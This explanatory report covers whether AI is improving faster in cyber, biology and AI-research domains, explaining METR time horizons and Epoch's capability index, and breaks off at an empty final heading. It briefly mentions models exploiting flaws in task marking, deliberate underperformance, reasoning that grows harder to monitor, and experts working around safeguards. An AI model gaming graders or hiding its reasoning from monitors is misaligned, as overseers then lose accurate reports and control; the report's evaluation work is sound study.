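# Is AI improving faster in high-stakes domains, and how can the trend be tracked?

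## What "improving faster" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies release new models every few months, and each generation usually does better than the last on most tests. In some fields, called high-stakes domains, greater AI ability could cause or speed severe, wide-scale harm. For example, a model that can find security flaws in software can help both people who repair the flaws and people who break in through them, and a model that can plan laboratory work can also plan dangerous laboratory work. Companies and governments watch cyberattack, biology and chemistry, and the automation of AI research most closely. People often say that AI is "improving faster" in these domains, but the phrase has at least two meanings, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the other.

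### Models, scaffolds and benchmarks

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so the models that qualify change quickly. Nearly all frontier models today are reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024 and write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one such model, briefly describes how OpenAI trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning. Roughly, the model attempts many problems, and the training process rewards the attempts that work. Over time the model learns to try different strategies and to recognise its own mistakes.

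A model on its own only turns input into output. To let it act, developers build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and lets it work in many steps. The model and scaffold together are called an agent, and test results measure the agent, not the model alone. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering tasks, to compare the strongest model in a minimal scaffold with the strongest agent that outside developers had built. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. New base models did not even match the previous generation's best agent. Anyone who plots scores over time without recording the scaffold can easily mistake a better scaffold for a better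 model.

SWE-bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Because the tasks stay the same, researchers can compare models released years apart, but every benchmark eventually reaches saturation, when the best models score too high for it to distinguish them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, the possibility that the model had seen the answers during training, so it built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Replacing the test is sensible, but it makes progress harder to track because scores on the old test can't rise above 100% and the new test has no earlier scores for comparison.

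Models have improved a lot since the start of most published trend data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes a model that can run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. It scores 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research by agents, against 52.6% for the previous version. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the higher of its two danger levels, because the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI launched a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, in November 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity.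 It also helped them develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them new.

In mid-2025, the best models that the UK AI Security Institute had tested completed hour-long software tasks a little over 40% of the time. Figures from that period are useful as early points on a trend line, but not as evidence of what current models cannot do.

### Which domains count as high-stakes

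The list of high-stakes domains comes mainly from safety frameworks, in which AI companies set out which dangerous abilities they look for and how they will respond. The three most relevant here are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). AISI's government test programme covers many of the same domains.

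| | Cyberattack | Biology and chemistry | Automated AI research | Other areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, as "AI self-improvement" | Under study: long-range autonomy, self-replication, deliberate underperformance in tests, undermining of safeguards, nuclear and radiological threats |
| Anthropic | No threshold | Yes, for existing and for novel weapons | Yes, within a wider category of automated research | Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings |
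| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes, together with nuclear and radiological threats | Yes | Harmful manipulation, misalignment |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes, in simplified form | Loss of control, strength of safeguards, effects on society |

Anthropic's row has an empty place because the company has no cyber threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the three companies' rules and treated cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI research as the shared core. It found that Anthropic had once left its cyber threshold undecided and then dropped the category in February 2026. Yet Anthropic warns that Fable 5.2's skills could serve "wide-reaching cyberattacks" and limits what the public version will do in cybersecurity, so the missing threshold does not mean that the company thinks the domain is safe.

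OpenAI is the most explicit about how a domain gets onto its list. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A capability must meet five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm, and the harm must be large enough to meet that definition. OpenAI must be able to measure the capability with tests that closely track the danger. The outcome must be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021. Finally, the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

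Under the measurability criterion, a danger that nobody can yet test for stays off the main list, however grave it is, so the list favors domains where good tests exist. Anthropic openly makes a similar choice. Its category of automated research also includes energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now it assesses only AI research, partly because that field "likely plays to AI systems' current strengths" and partly because it is easier to assess. If companies look first where models are already strong, unusually quick progress in high-stakes domains may partly reflect how the list was drawn up.

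Some lists are broader. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, includes harmful manipulation and loss of control. But there is most evidence about the pace of progress in the three domains that Anterola and colleagues compared.

### Why general skill matters

Each of these domains overlaps with ordinary science and software. To attack a program, for example, a model has to read someone else's code, guess where it might fail, write something that triggers the failure, run it and try again. Apart from its purpose, this is very close to debugging. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which first announced that Astra might be dangerous, reported advances in coding by agents and in cybersecurity together.

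In biology, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could design plasmids, circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. This involves finding and retrieving the right DNA sequences from online databases, joining them in the correct order and writing a properly formatted file. AISI judged that AI help might cut the process from weeks to days, and it credited most of the gain to general abilities, such as gathering information from several sources and using specialist software. The same models still struggled to complete a design from start to finish, sometimes because they joined the sequences in the wrong order, even though models by then already beat biologists with doctorates on AISI's written questions. General skill helps, but it does not improve performance equally across every part of a domain.

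Google DeepMind concludes that assessments of severe risks must include cross-cutting abilities such as reasoning, tool use and scientific understanding. AI research is a special case because gains there can also improve other abilities. A model that is better at coding and running experiments is more useful for building its successor, which may then be better at everything. Anthropic argues that automated AI research alone could speed up progress so much that all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly.

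### Acceleration and concentration

The claim that AI is improving faster in a domain may mean that progress there is faster than it was in the past, which is acceleration. It may also mean that progress there is faster than in other domains over the same period, which is concentration.

Both need a unit of progress. A common one is the time horizon, which is the length of task that researchers predict a model will complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured in skilled human working time. The doubling time is the number of months the horizon takes to double. Suppose the horizon in some domain goes from one hour to two, then to four, then to eight, with eight months between each. People might call this accelerating in everyday speech because each gain in hours is larger than the last, but the doubling time and the rate are constant. In the stricter sense,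 progress accelerates only if the doubling time gets shorter. If it fell from eight months to four, the rate would go from one and a half doublings a year to three, and the slope ratio (the rate after a chosen date divided by the rate before it) would be 2.

Anthropic likewise defines double the rate of progress as two years of normal progress in one year. In its example, more computing power and better methods together normally give a ninefold gain in a year. Doubling that rate gives an 81-fold gain (nine times nine) rather than an 18-fold one.

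Public statements are often imprecise about this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that frontier capabilities "are rapidly accelerating" but gave no rate, and the phrase could describe steady exponential growth about as well as a rise in the growth rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was more specific in its December 2025 report, which put the doubling time for its cyber tasks at roughly eight months, as an upper bound. AISI later wrote that the length of these tasks had been doubling every few months and that the doubling had become faster over time. That is a claim of acceleration, but only for one set of cyber tasks that AISI itself calls narrow. It doesn't show whether the acceleration is concentrated in cyber, because software, mathematics and office work may have sped up just as much over the same months.

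Progress can also be strongly concentrated in one domain without accelerating. For example, capability in that domain might double every four months for years while capability in others doubles every eight. The difference affects which tests are needed. If progress is speeding up everywhere at once, a good measure of general ability should give warning about cyberattack and biology too. If it is concentrated in a few dangerous fields, the change will be averaged away in a general measure, and only tests within each field will detect it in time.

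A third question is whether safeguards are keeping up, which neither kind of trend shows. Safeguards have their own trends, which are mixed. The UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get around the newer model's protections. But it also found weaknesses in every system it tested. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. However, OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor for signs of misbehaviour.

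Safeguards can also distort measurements of capability. Fable 5.2 passes many biology and cybersecurity questions to weaker models, so Anthropic used Mythos 5.2, a sister model with restricted access, for the cyber and protein-design rows of Fable 5.2's score table. An outsider who could test only the public version might see progress in these domains level off while the underlying ability kept growing.

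### Level and rate

How good models are in a domain (the level) is easy to confuse with how quickly they are getting better (the rate). As a made-up example, suppose that models have a time horizon of two hours in programming and one minute in operating a computer by looking at the screen, and that both horizons double every four months. The rates are equal, so progress is not concentrated in either domain, but the levels are far apart. Two hours is 120 times one minute, which is log₂(120), or about 6.9, doublings. At four months per doubling, screen work is about 28 months behind programming.

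Screen work also stays 28 months behind programming. By the time it reaches two hours, programming has gone through the same 6.9 doublings and stands at 240 hours, or six working weeks. The gap in hours has grown enormously, even though the lag in months hasn't changed. If screen work instead doubled every three months, it would gain one doubling a year on programming (four against three) and would still need almost seven years to catch up. A domain can therefore improve faster than any other and remain among the weakest for a long time.

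On AISI's tests, models passed the expert baseline for open-ended biology questions at the beginning of 2024, but no model completed an expert-level cyber task until 2025. These dates don't show that models improved faster in biology. They depend on where models started and how hard AISI's experts made each test, so the gap could have appeared even if both fields had improved at the same rate. Someone worried about harm needs the level to judge how close a danger is now, and the rate to judge how long there is to prepare. A domain that is improving slowly but is close to a dangerous level can be more urgent than one that is improving quickly but is still far away.

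## Measuring progress by the length of tasks AI can complete

The best-known estimates of the time horizon come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because individual benchmarks saturate more and more quickly, which makes it hard to compare models as far apart as GPT-2, from 2019, and today's. A measure based on hours of skilled human work doesn't saturate in the same way as long as people can keep writing and timing longer tasks, which was possible for about a year.

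### From tasks to success rates

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. The first has 66 tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script. The second has 97 tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. For example, finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The third has seven machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. Most of the suite is software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so it is close to two of the high-stakes domains. A program can mark every task.

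METR counts a task as long only if it is one connected piece of work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its estimates, gives the example of 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems. METR treats these as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could work on them in parallel. Debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes the next fault, is closer to what METR means by a long task.

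Kwa and colleagues then timed skilled people doing the tasks. These people had about five years of relevant experience on average and worked with much the same instructions and tools as the models. The team used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful completion times, an average on a logarithmic scale that keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. The team estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which it had no human timings.

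The task times are based on people who are new to each task. On METR's own code, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same problems. An eight-hour task in the suite therefore takes a capable newcomer eight hours, but would take someone who knows the code well perhaps an hour or so.

METR next tests each model on a small separate set of tasks, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to ability. This effort to draw out a model's best performance is called elicitation. METR then runs the agent on the main suite, six times per task (the 2025 paper used eight), with a limit on time and on the token budget, the amount of text the model may read and write. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the pass mark is roughly what a skilled person achieves. Afterwards, reviewers look for runs in which the model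 gained its score by exploiting a flaw in the marking, and check whether a larger token budget would have helped.

The time horizon doesn't depend on how long the agent takes. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 12-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, though people often misread it as how long a model can work unattended.

### The success curve

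Models fail more often as tasks get longer. For each model, METR fits a curve to this decline:

log-odds of success = a − b·log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, say in minutes. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. The number a reflects how capable the model is overall, and b how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0, so the 50% horizon is the value of t at which a = b·log₂(t).

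Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 240 minutes and b is 0.6. Then a is 0.6 × log₂(240), or about 4.74. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Setting the log-odds to 1.39 gives log₂(t) = (4.74 − 1.39) / 0.6, or about 5.6. The model's 80% horizon is therefore about 48 minutes, compared with four hours at 50%.

The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at the horizon. This model would complete about 77% of one-hour tasks, 35% of eight-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. The example is fairly typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

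### Is 50% success too low a bar?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for language models, thinks the headline figure makes the models look better than they are. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that reliability has always been the main weakness of generative AI, and that a graph based on only 50% success doesn't address it at all. He also points out that when people said a new model had "broken" METR's graph, this was true only at the 50% level. At 80% or 95% success, the same set of tasks still had plenty of room left.

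METR also publishes 80% horizons but declines to publish 99% ones. Measuring them would require many more tasks, and these would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. A few broken tasks could also spoil the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to look similar because the 50% and 80% trends are similar to each other, with doubling times of 207 and 204 days in the 2025 paper.

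At very high reliability, such as 99%, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve, and the data can hardly settle which curve is right. The formula puts the 99% horizon of the four-hour model in the example at a little over one minute. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises another reasonable possibility, in which the chance of success halves with every additional 240 minutes of task length, like radioactive decay. That curve passes through the same 50% point, but it gives an 80% horizon of 77 minutes and a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes, three times as long as the formula gives.

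Marcus seems right about the level. Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it needs the 80% figure, or something stricter that nobody has measured. His objection is much weaker when applied to the rate. If b is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double in the same time. There is some evidence that b is close to constant. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) compared METR's original method, which gives each model its own b, with a version that uses one b for all models. The version with a shared b predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures.

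A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length tends to do some of them dependably and others not at all, rather than having an even chance on each. METR found that on tasks of roughly GPT-5's horizon, a little over two hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across the whole data set, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of one model on one task all ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

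In high-stakes domains, an attacker who can tolerate many failures doesn't need a reliable model, and a 50% success threshold may even be too strict for them. But repeated attempts only help on tasks where results vary from run to run.

### The trend since 2019

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, for models released from 2019 to early 2025. Over that period the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

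To test how much chance could have affected the result, the team resampled the task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and recalculated the doubling time. It stayed between 166 and 240 days in 95% of these trials, a narrow range compared with the uncertainty about any single model's horizon. Single-model estimates are less certain because tasks that take humans equally long vary widely in how hard they are for AI. A suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon together, which moves the trend line up without changing its slope. The team therefore trusted the slope more than the individual points.

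They already suspected that growth had sped up, because o3's time horizon was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain. On SWE-bench Verified, a filtered version of SWE-bench, their method gave a doubling time of only about 70 days, though they thought the benchmark's time labels might understate how long its easier problems take.

In January 2026, METR released a revised suite of 228 tasks and re-estimated the length of tasks that 14 models can complete. The table shows the doubling times on the original and revised suites and the annual growth each implies.

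| Task suite | Models released | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 170 tasks | Since 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 | 3.6-fold |
| Original, 170 tasks | Since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 | 4.6-fold |
| Original, 170 tasks | Since 2024 | 109 days | None given | 10-fold |
| Revised, 228 tasks | Since 2019, with old estimates for the earliest models | 196 days | None given | 3.6-fold |
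| Revised, 228 tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 | 6.9-fold |
| Revised, 228 tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days | None given | 17-fold |

The rate since 2024 on the revised suite is about 2.2 times the rate for the whole period. The slope ratio, which compares the rate since 2024 with the rate before 2024, would be higher because the earlier rate was below the whole-period rate.

Some of this apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks. On the revised suite, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Its switch to different testing software had a smaller effect.

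But the revision can't account for all of the acceleration, since the original suite also has a doubling time of 109 days since 2024. Horizons on software tasks have probably been growing faster than they did before 2024. The size of the increase is far less certain, because the recent window is short and contains few models, and its starting date is a matter of choice. Finding out whether the acceleration is concentrated in software requires horizons measured in other domains, including the UK AI Security Institute's measurements for cyber tasks.

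### Running out of long tasks

A task suite can measure a model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, only if the model fails a good number of the tasks. If the model completes nearly all of them, researchers have few failures to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, so they have to extrapolate the horizon.

The problem was already visible with Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives the model's horizon as four hours and 50 minutes. On the revised suite, the estimate rose to five hours and 20 minutes, with an interval from just under three hours to about 12 hours. The top of the interval had been 21 hours on the original suite.

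Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, appeared about two and a half months later, in February 2026. METR's estimate was around 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes Rein's warning: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the model was clearly better than its predecessors, but that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in those months was real or a statistical artefact.

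This is perhaps too cautious about the direction of the surprise. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below 15. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who by then worked at METR, declined to take the 12-hour figure literally but already thought the forecast much too conservative. That figure can be informative despite its very wide error bars, because it came ten months before the end of the year.

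METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the revised suite, then only weeks old, as nearly saturated. The next major estimate was for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts it at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and adds that only five of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours. When METR added the model to its chart on May 8, 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

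Marcus's point about headroom has some practical use. If 80% horizons are about five times shorter than 50% horizons, they should reach any given ceiling about 2.3 doublings later. With a doubling time of 131 days, that is roughly ten months during which evaluators could still use the 80% horizon to tell models apart.

METR wrote longer tasks for a new round of tests and published the results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes tasks that should take people far longer than anything in the old suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The most recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling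 roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites a report in The Information for both figures.

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means roughly tenfold growth in a year. This lies between the two recent rates on the January suite (89 days since 2024 and 131 days since 2023), so the trend on the new tasks has neither collapsed nor clearly accelerated further. Both news reports say the original chart showed a doubling every four months, which is close to METR's later estimate for models since 2023. But the 2025 paper reported seven months, so comparing 3.6 months with four misses most of the change.

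A working week is also about 40 hours, the 80th percentile of Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues projected from their own trend that the horizon would pass one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Getting there from 40 hours takes about two more doublings. At 3.6 months each, they would take a little over seven months, which would bring the date forward to the middle of 2027. This naive calculation assumes that hours on the old and new suites are comparable.

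### How solid are the human times?

The findings above all depend on knowing how long tasks take people, but few of the long tasks have been timed. In the January 2026 suite, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Over the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian put the share of tasks that rely on an expert's estimate at 29%. Shorter tasks typically have about four timed attempts each. Long tasks are presumably timed less often because each attempt at a 16-hour task takes a skilled engineer two days and may still fail.

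In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin regards this problem as close to fatal. He argues that the tasks are contrived, so the results may not carry over to real work, and that METR bases its conclusions on a very small, biased sample of people drawn from the researchers' own peers. He thinks the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers or pose severe risks.

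The sample is small. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested in late November whether this undermines the trend. METR treats each task's human time as known exactly, but the reanalysis carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

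If METR's contractors are all twice as fast as typical engineers, every time horizon is half as long as it should be, but the doubling time is unchanged because every estimate is off by the same factor.

Failed attempts raise a similar problem. Of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks in the 2025 paper, 286 succeeded, and METR leaves the failures out when it calculates a task's length. People who would have needed much longer may have given up, so the recorded times are probably too short. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

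An error that affects long tasks more than short ones could distort the trend. If more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, METR would have understated the length of long tasks more than that of short ones. Recent models would then have longer horizons than the chart shows, and the true doubling time would be shorter. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this and asked METR for it. Estimated times could also distort the trend if experts tend to guess too high or too low for long tasks in particular. Witkin's criticism is therefore strong against any claim that a model has a horizon of exactly 12 hours, but much weaker against the claim that horizons double in months rather than years.

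### Equal multiples are not always equal gains

It is unclear how much progress a doubling represents. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. The tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 therefore counts as the same size step as the one from 30 minutes to five hours, and the two look identical on the chart.

In an October 2026 reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They fitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The curve can bend but never fall, and all 26 models share it. In a second version, they also used item response theory, which estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together from the results. This let them compare how hard each task proved for AI with how long it takes people.

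The curve was almost flat between about two and 30 minutes, and nearly straight elsewhere. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI model than one that takes three. Once a model can do the three-minute tasks, it needs only a small improvement to do most of the 25-minute ones, so its horizon rises sharply. Going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger improvement.

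The authors checked whether they were fitting noise by dividing the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitting their curves to four groups at a time and predicting the results on the fifth. Both versions beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. The gain was concentrated among models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and for most individual models it was too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

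None of this overturns the exponential trend, which the paper says it does not challenge. METR fits its success curves without using release dates, so its method did not build in the steady growth it observed. The paper's estimates of each model's ability, rescaled to fit on the same chart, were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than the paper's own corrected horizons were. METR's straight-line assumption gives some wrong answers in minutes, but it seems to have accidentally produced a good measure of ability. If that is right, the flat stretch can't explain away the faster growth since 2024, because the same acceleration would appear in the ability estimates.

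*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a deeper objection to reading either set of numbers as amounts of progress. Lewis argues that to say whether AI is improving exponentially, or whether a new model is a big leap, we need a scale on which each step always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. In Lewis's view, no such scale exists for AI capability. Every available measure tracks something related to capability and may stretch or compress it. The flat region is a clear example of such a distortion in the time horizon. Ability estimates avoid this distortion, but their unit depends on the statistical model behind them.

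It is safest to interpret a doubling time as describing how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is growing, which is useful to know even if nobody can say how much cleverer the models became.

The same caution applies even more to METR's newest and longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian only had data on tasks that take humans up to about 30 hours, and they warn that there is no prior reason to expect the nearly straight relationship between human time and difficulty for AI to continue beyond that. If difficulty levels off again somewhere between a day and a week, horizons would rise sharply even if models improved little. If it rises more steeply, horizons would stall even as models kept improving. A method that assumes a straight line would not reveal either change.

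## Combining many benchmarks into one capability scale

METR's time horizon depends on one suite of tasks, which METR had to extend when it became too easy for the models. The research organisation Epoch AI instead combines results from many existing benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As old benchmarks become too easy, harder ones continue the trend on the same scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), written with funding from Google DeepMind, sets out the method. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

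### Why one benchmark is not enough

Saturation has a counterpart at the bottom of the scale, where two weak models both score about 0% even if one is much better than the other. The period in which a benchmark can distinguish between models can be short. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules an agent has to work out for itself. At its launch every frontier system scored below 1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%. Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the benchmark's standard scaffold, and 99.9% with an adapter from OpenAI that keeps the model's hidden reasoning between steps. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so the rise took at most seven months. ARC-AGI-3 scores would be useless for comparing the models of 2024, and scores with OpenAI's adapter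 already leave no room to measure further improvement.

Percentages also mislead about pace. If ability grows steadily, scores on any one benchmark rise slowly at first, then quickly, then level off. Someone who looked only at the steep part would wrongly conclude that progress had accelerated. Watching several benchmarks saturate in quick succession doesn't help much because, as Ho and colleagues point out, you can't tell from raw scores how hard the benchmarks are relative to one another.

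### A formula for benchmark scores

The ECI borrows its formula from item response theory:

predicted score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both in the same units. The slope α controls how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. METR fits the same kind of curve but measures difficulty by how long humans take to do a task, while Epoch infers it from the scores.

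Suppose two models have capabilities of 150 and 160, and two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.2. The weaker model's capability is 20 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty, so its predicted score is σ(0.2 × 20) = σ(4), or 98.2%.

| | Model at 150 | Model at 160 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmark, D = 130 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 percentage points |
| Hard benchmark, D = 155 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46.2 percentage points |

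The models are ten points apart in both rows, but the difference is obvious only on the hard benchmark. The gap of 1.6 percentage points on the easy one could easily be chance. Epoch AI's *Methodology* models the typical random variation in a score as 2s√(p(1 − p)), where p is the expected score and s is the benchmark's noise at 50%. Epoch starts by assuming that s is about ten percentage points for a typical benchmark. The weaker model's score would then vary by about 2.7 percentage points on the easy benchmark, more than the gap between the models, and by about nine on the hard benchmark, where the gap is 46.

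The slope depends largely on how much the questions differ in difficulty. According to *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, a benchmark's designer can choose questions of similar difficulty, which separate models very sharply over a narrow range, or questions of mixed difficulty, which cover a wide range. Mixed questions give noisier results because few of them are at the right difficulty for any particular model. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a model's score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points. On WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming and has a slope of 0.08, the same rise takes about 35 points.

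The formula also gives a rough lifespan for a benchmark, which is most useful while the best models' scores climb from 20% to 80%. That climb takes 2 ln(4)/α points, or about 14 points when α is 0.2. The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year, so such a benchmark stays in this range for about one year. At the earlier pace of six points a year, it would have stayed there for more than two. WeirdML has a shallower slope, so it would last two and a half years even at the recent pace. These figures agree well with Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, which says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

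### How overlapping results join the benchmarks

Most models have scores on only a few benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They could still compare two models with no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores linked the benchmarks those two had taken.

Suppose again that every slope is 0.2. Model A scores 50% on benchmark X, so its capability equals X's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on X, which puts it ten points above A. B also scores 50% on benchmark Y, so Y must be ten points harder than X. Model C was never tested on X, but it scores 73% on Y, which puts it five points above B and 15 above A.

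In practice nobody knows the slopes in advance, but they can be worked out from the overlaps too. According to the formula, two models' scores on a benchmark, converted to log-odds, differ by the benchmark's slope, α, times the gap in the models' capabilities. That gap is the same on every benchmark, so if the models' log-odds differ twice as much on one benchmark as on another, the first benchmark's slope must be twice as steep.

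This leaves the zero point and the size of the unit undecided, because the predictions stay the same if you add 50 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. Epoch settles both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. The scale has no maximum, and a score such as 160 is meaningful only in comparison with another model's score.

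No set of values fits real scores perfectly, so the 2025 paper chose the values whose predictions came closest to the observed scores. Epoch has since switched to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Claude Fable 5, for example, has an ECI of 162.5 with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At the recent pace, that interval covers about five and a half months of progress, compared with about 16 months for the interval around METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

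The fit uses no information about release dates or computing power, yet the best scores rise in a fairly straight line over time. Ho and colleagues also found that capability scores predicted METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. The scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. When the index launched, five ECI points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon. If that still holds, a rise of 14 points a year means a doubling about every 4.3 months, almost exactly METR's figure of 131 days for models since 2023.

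### The pace at the frontier

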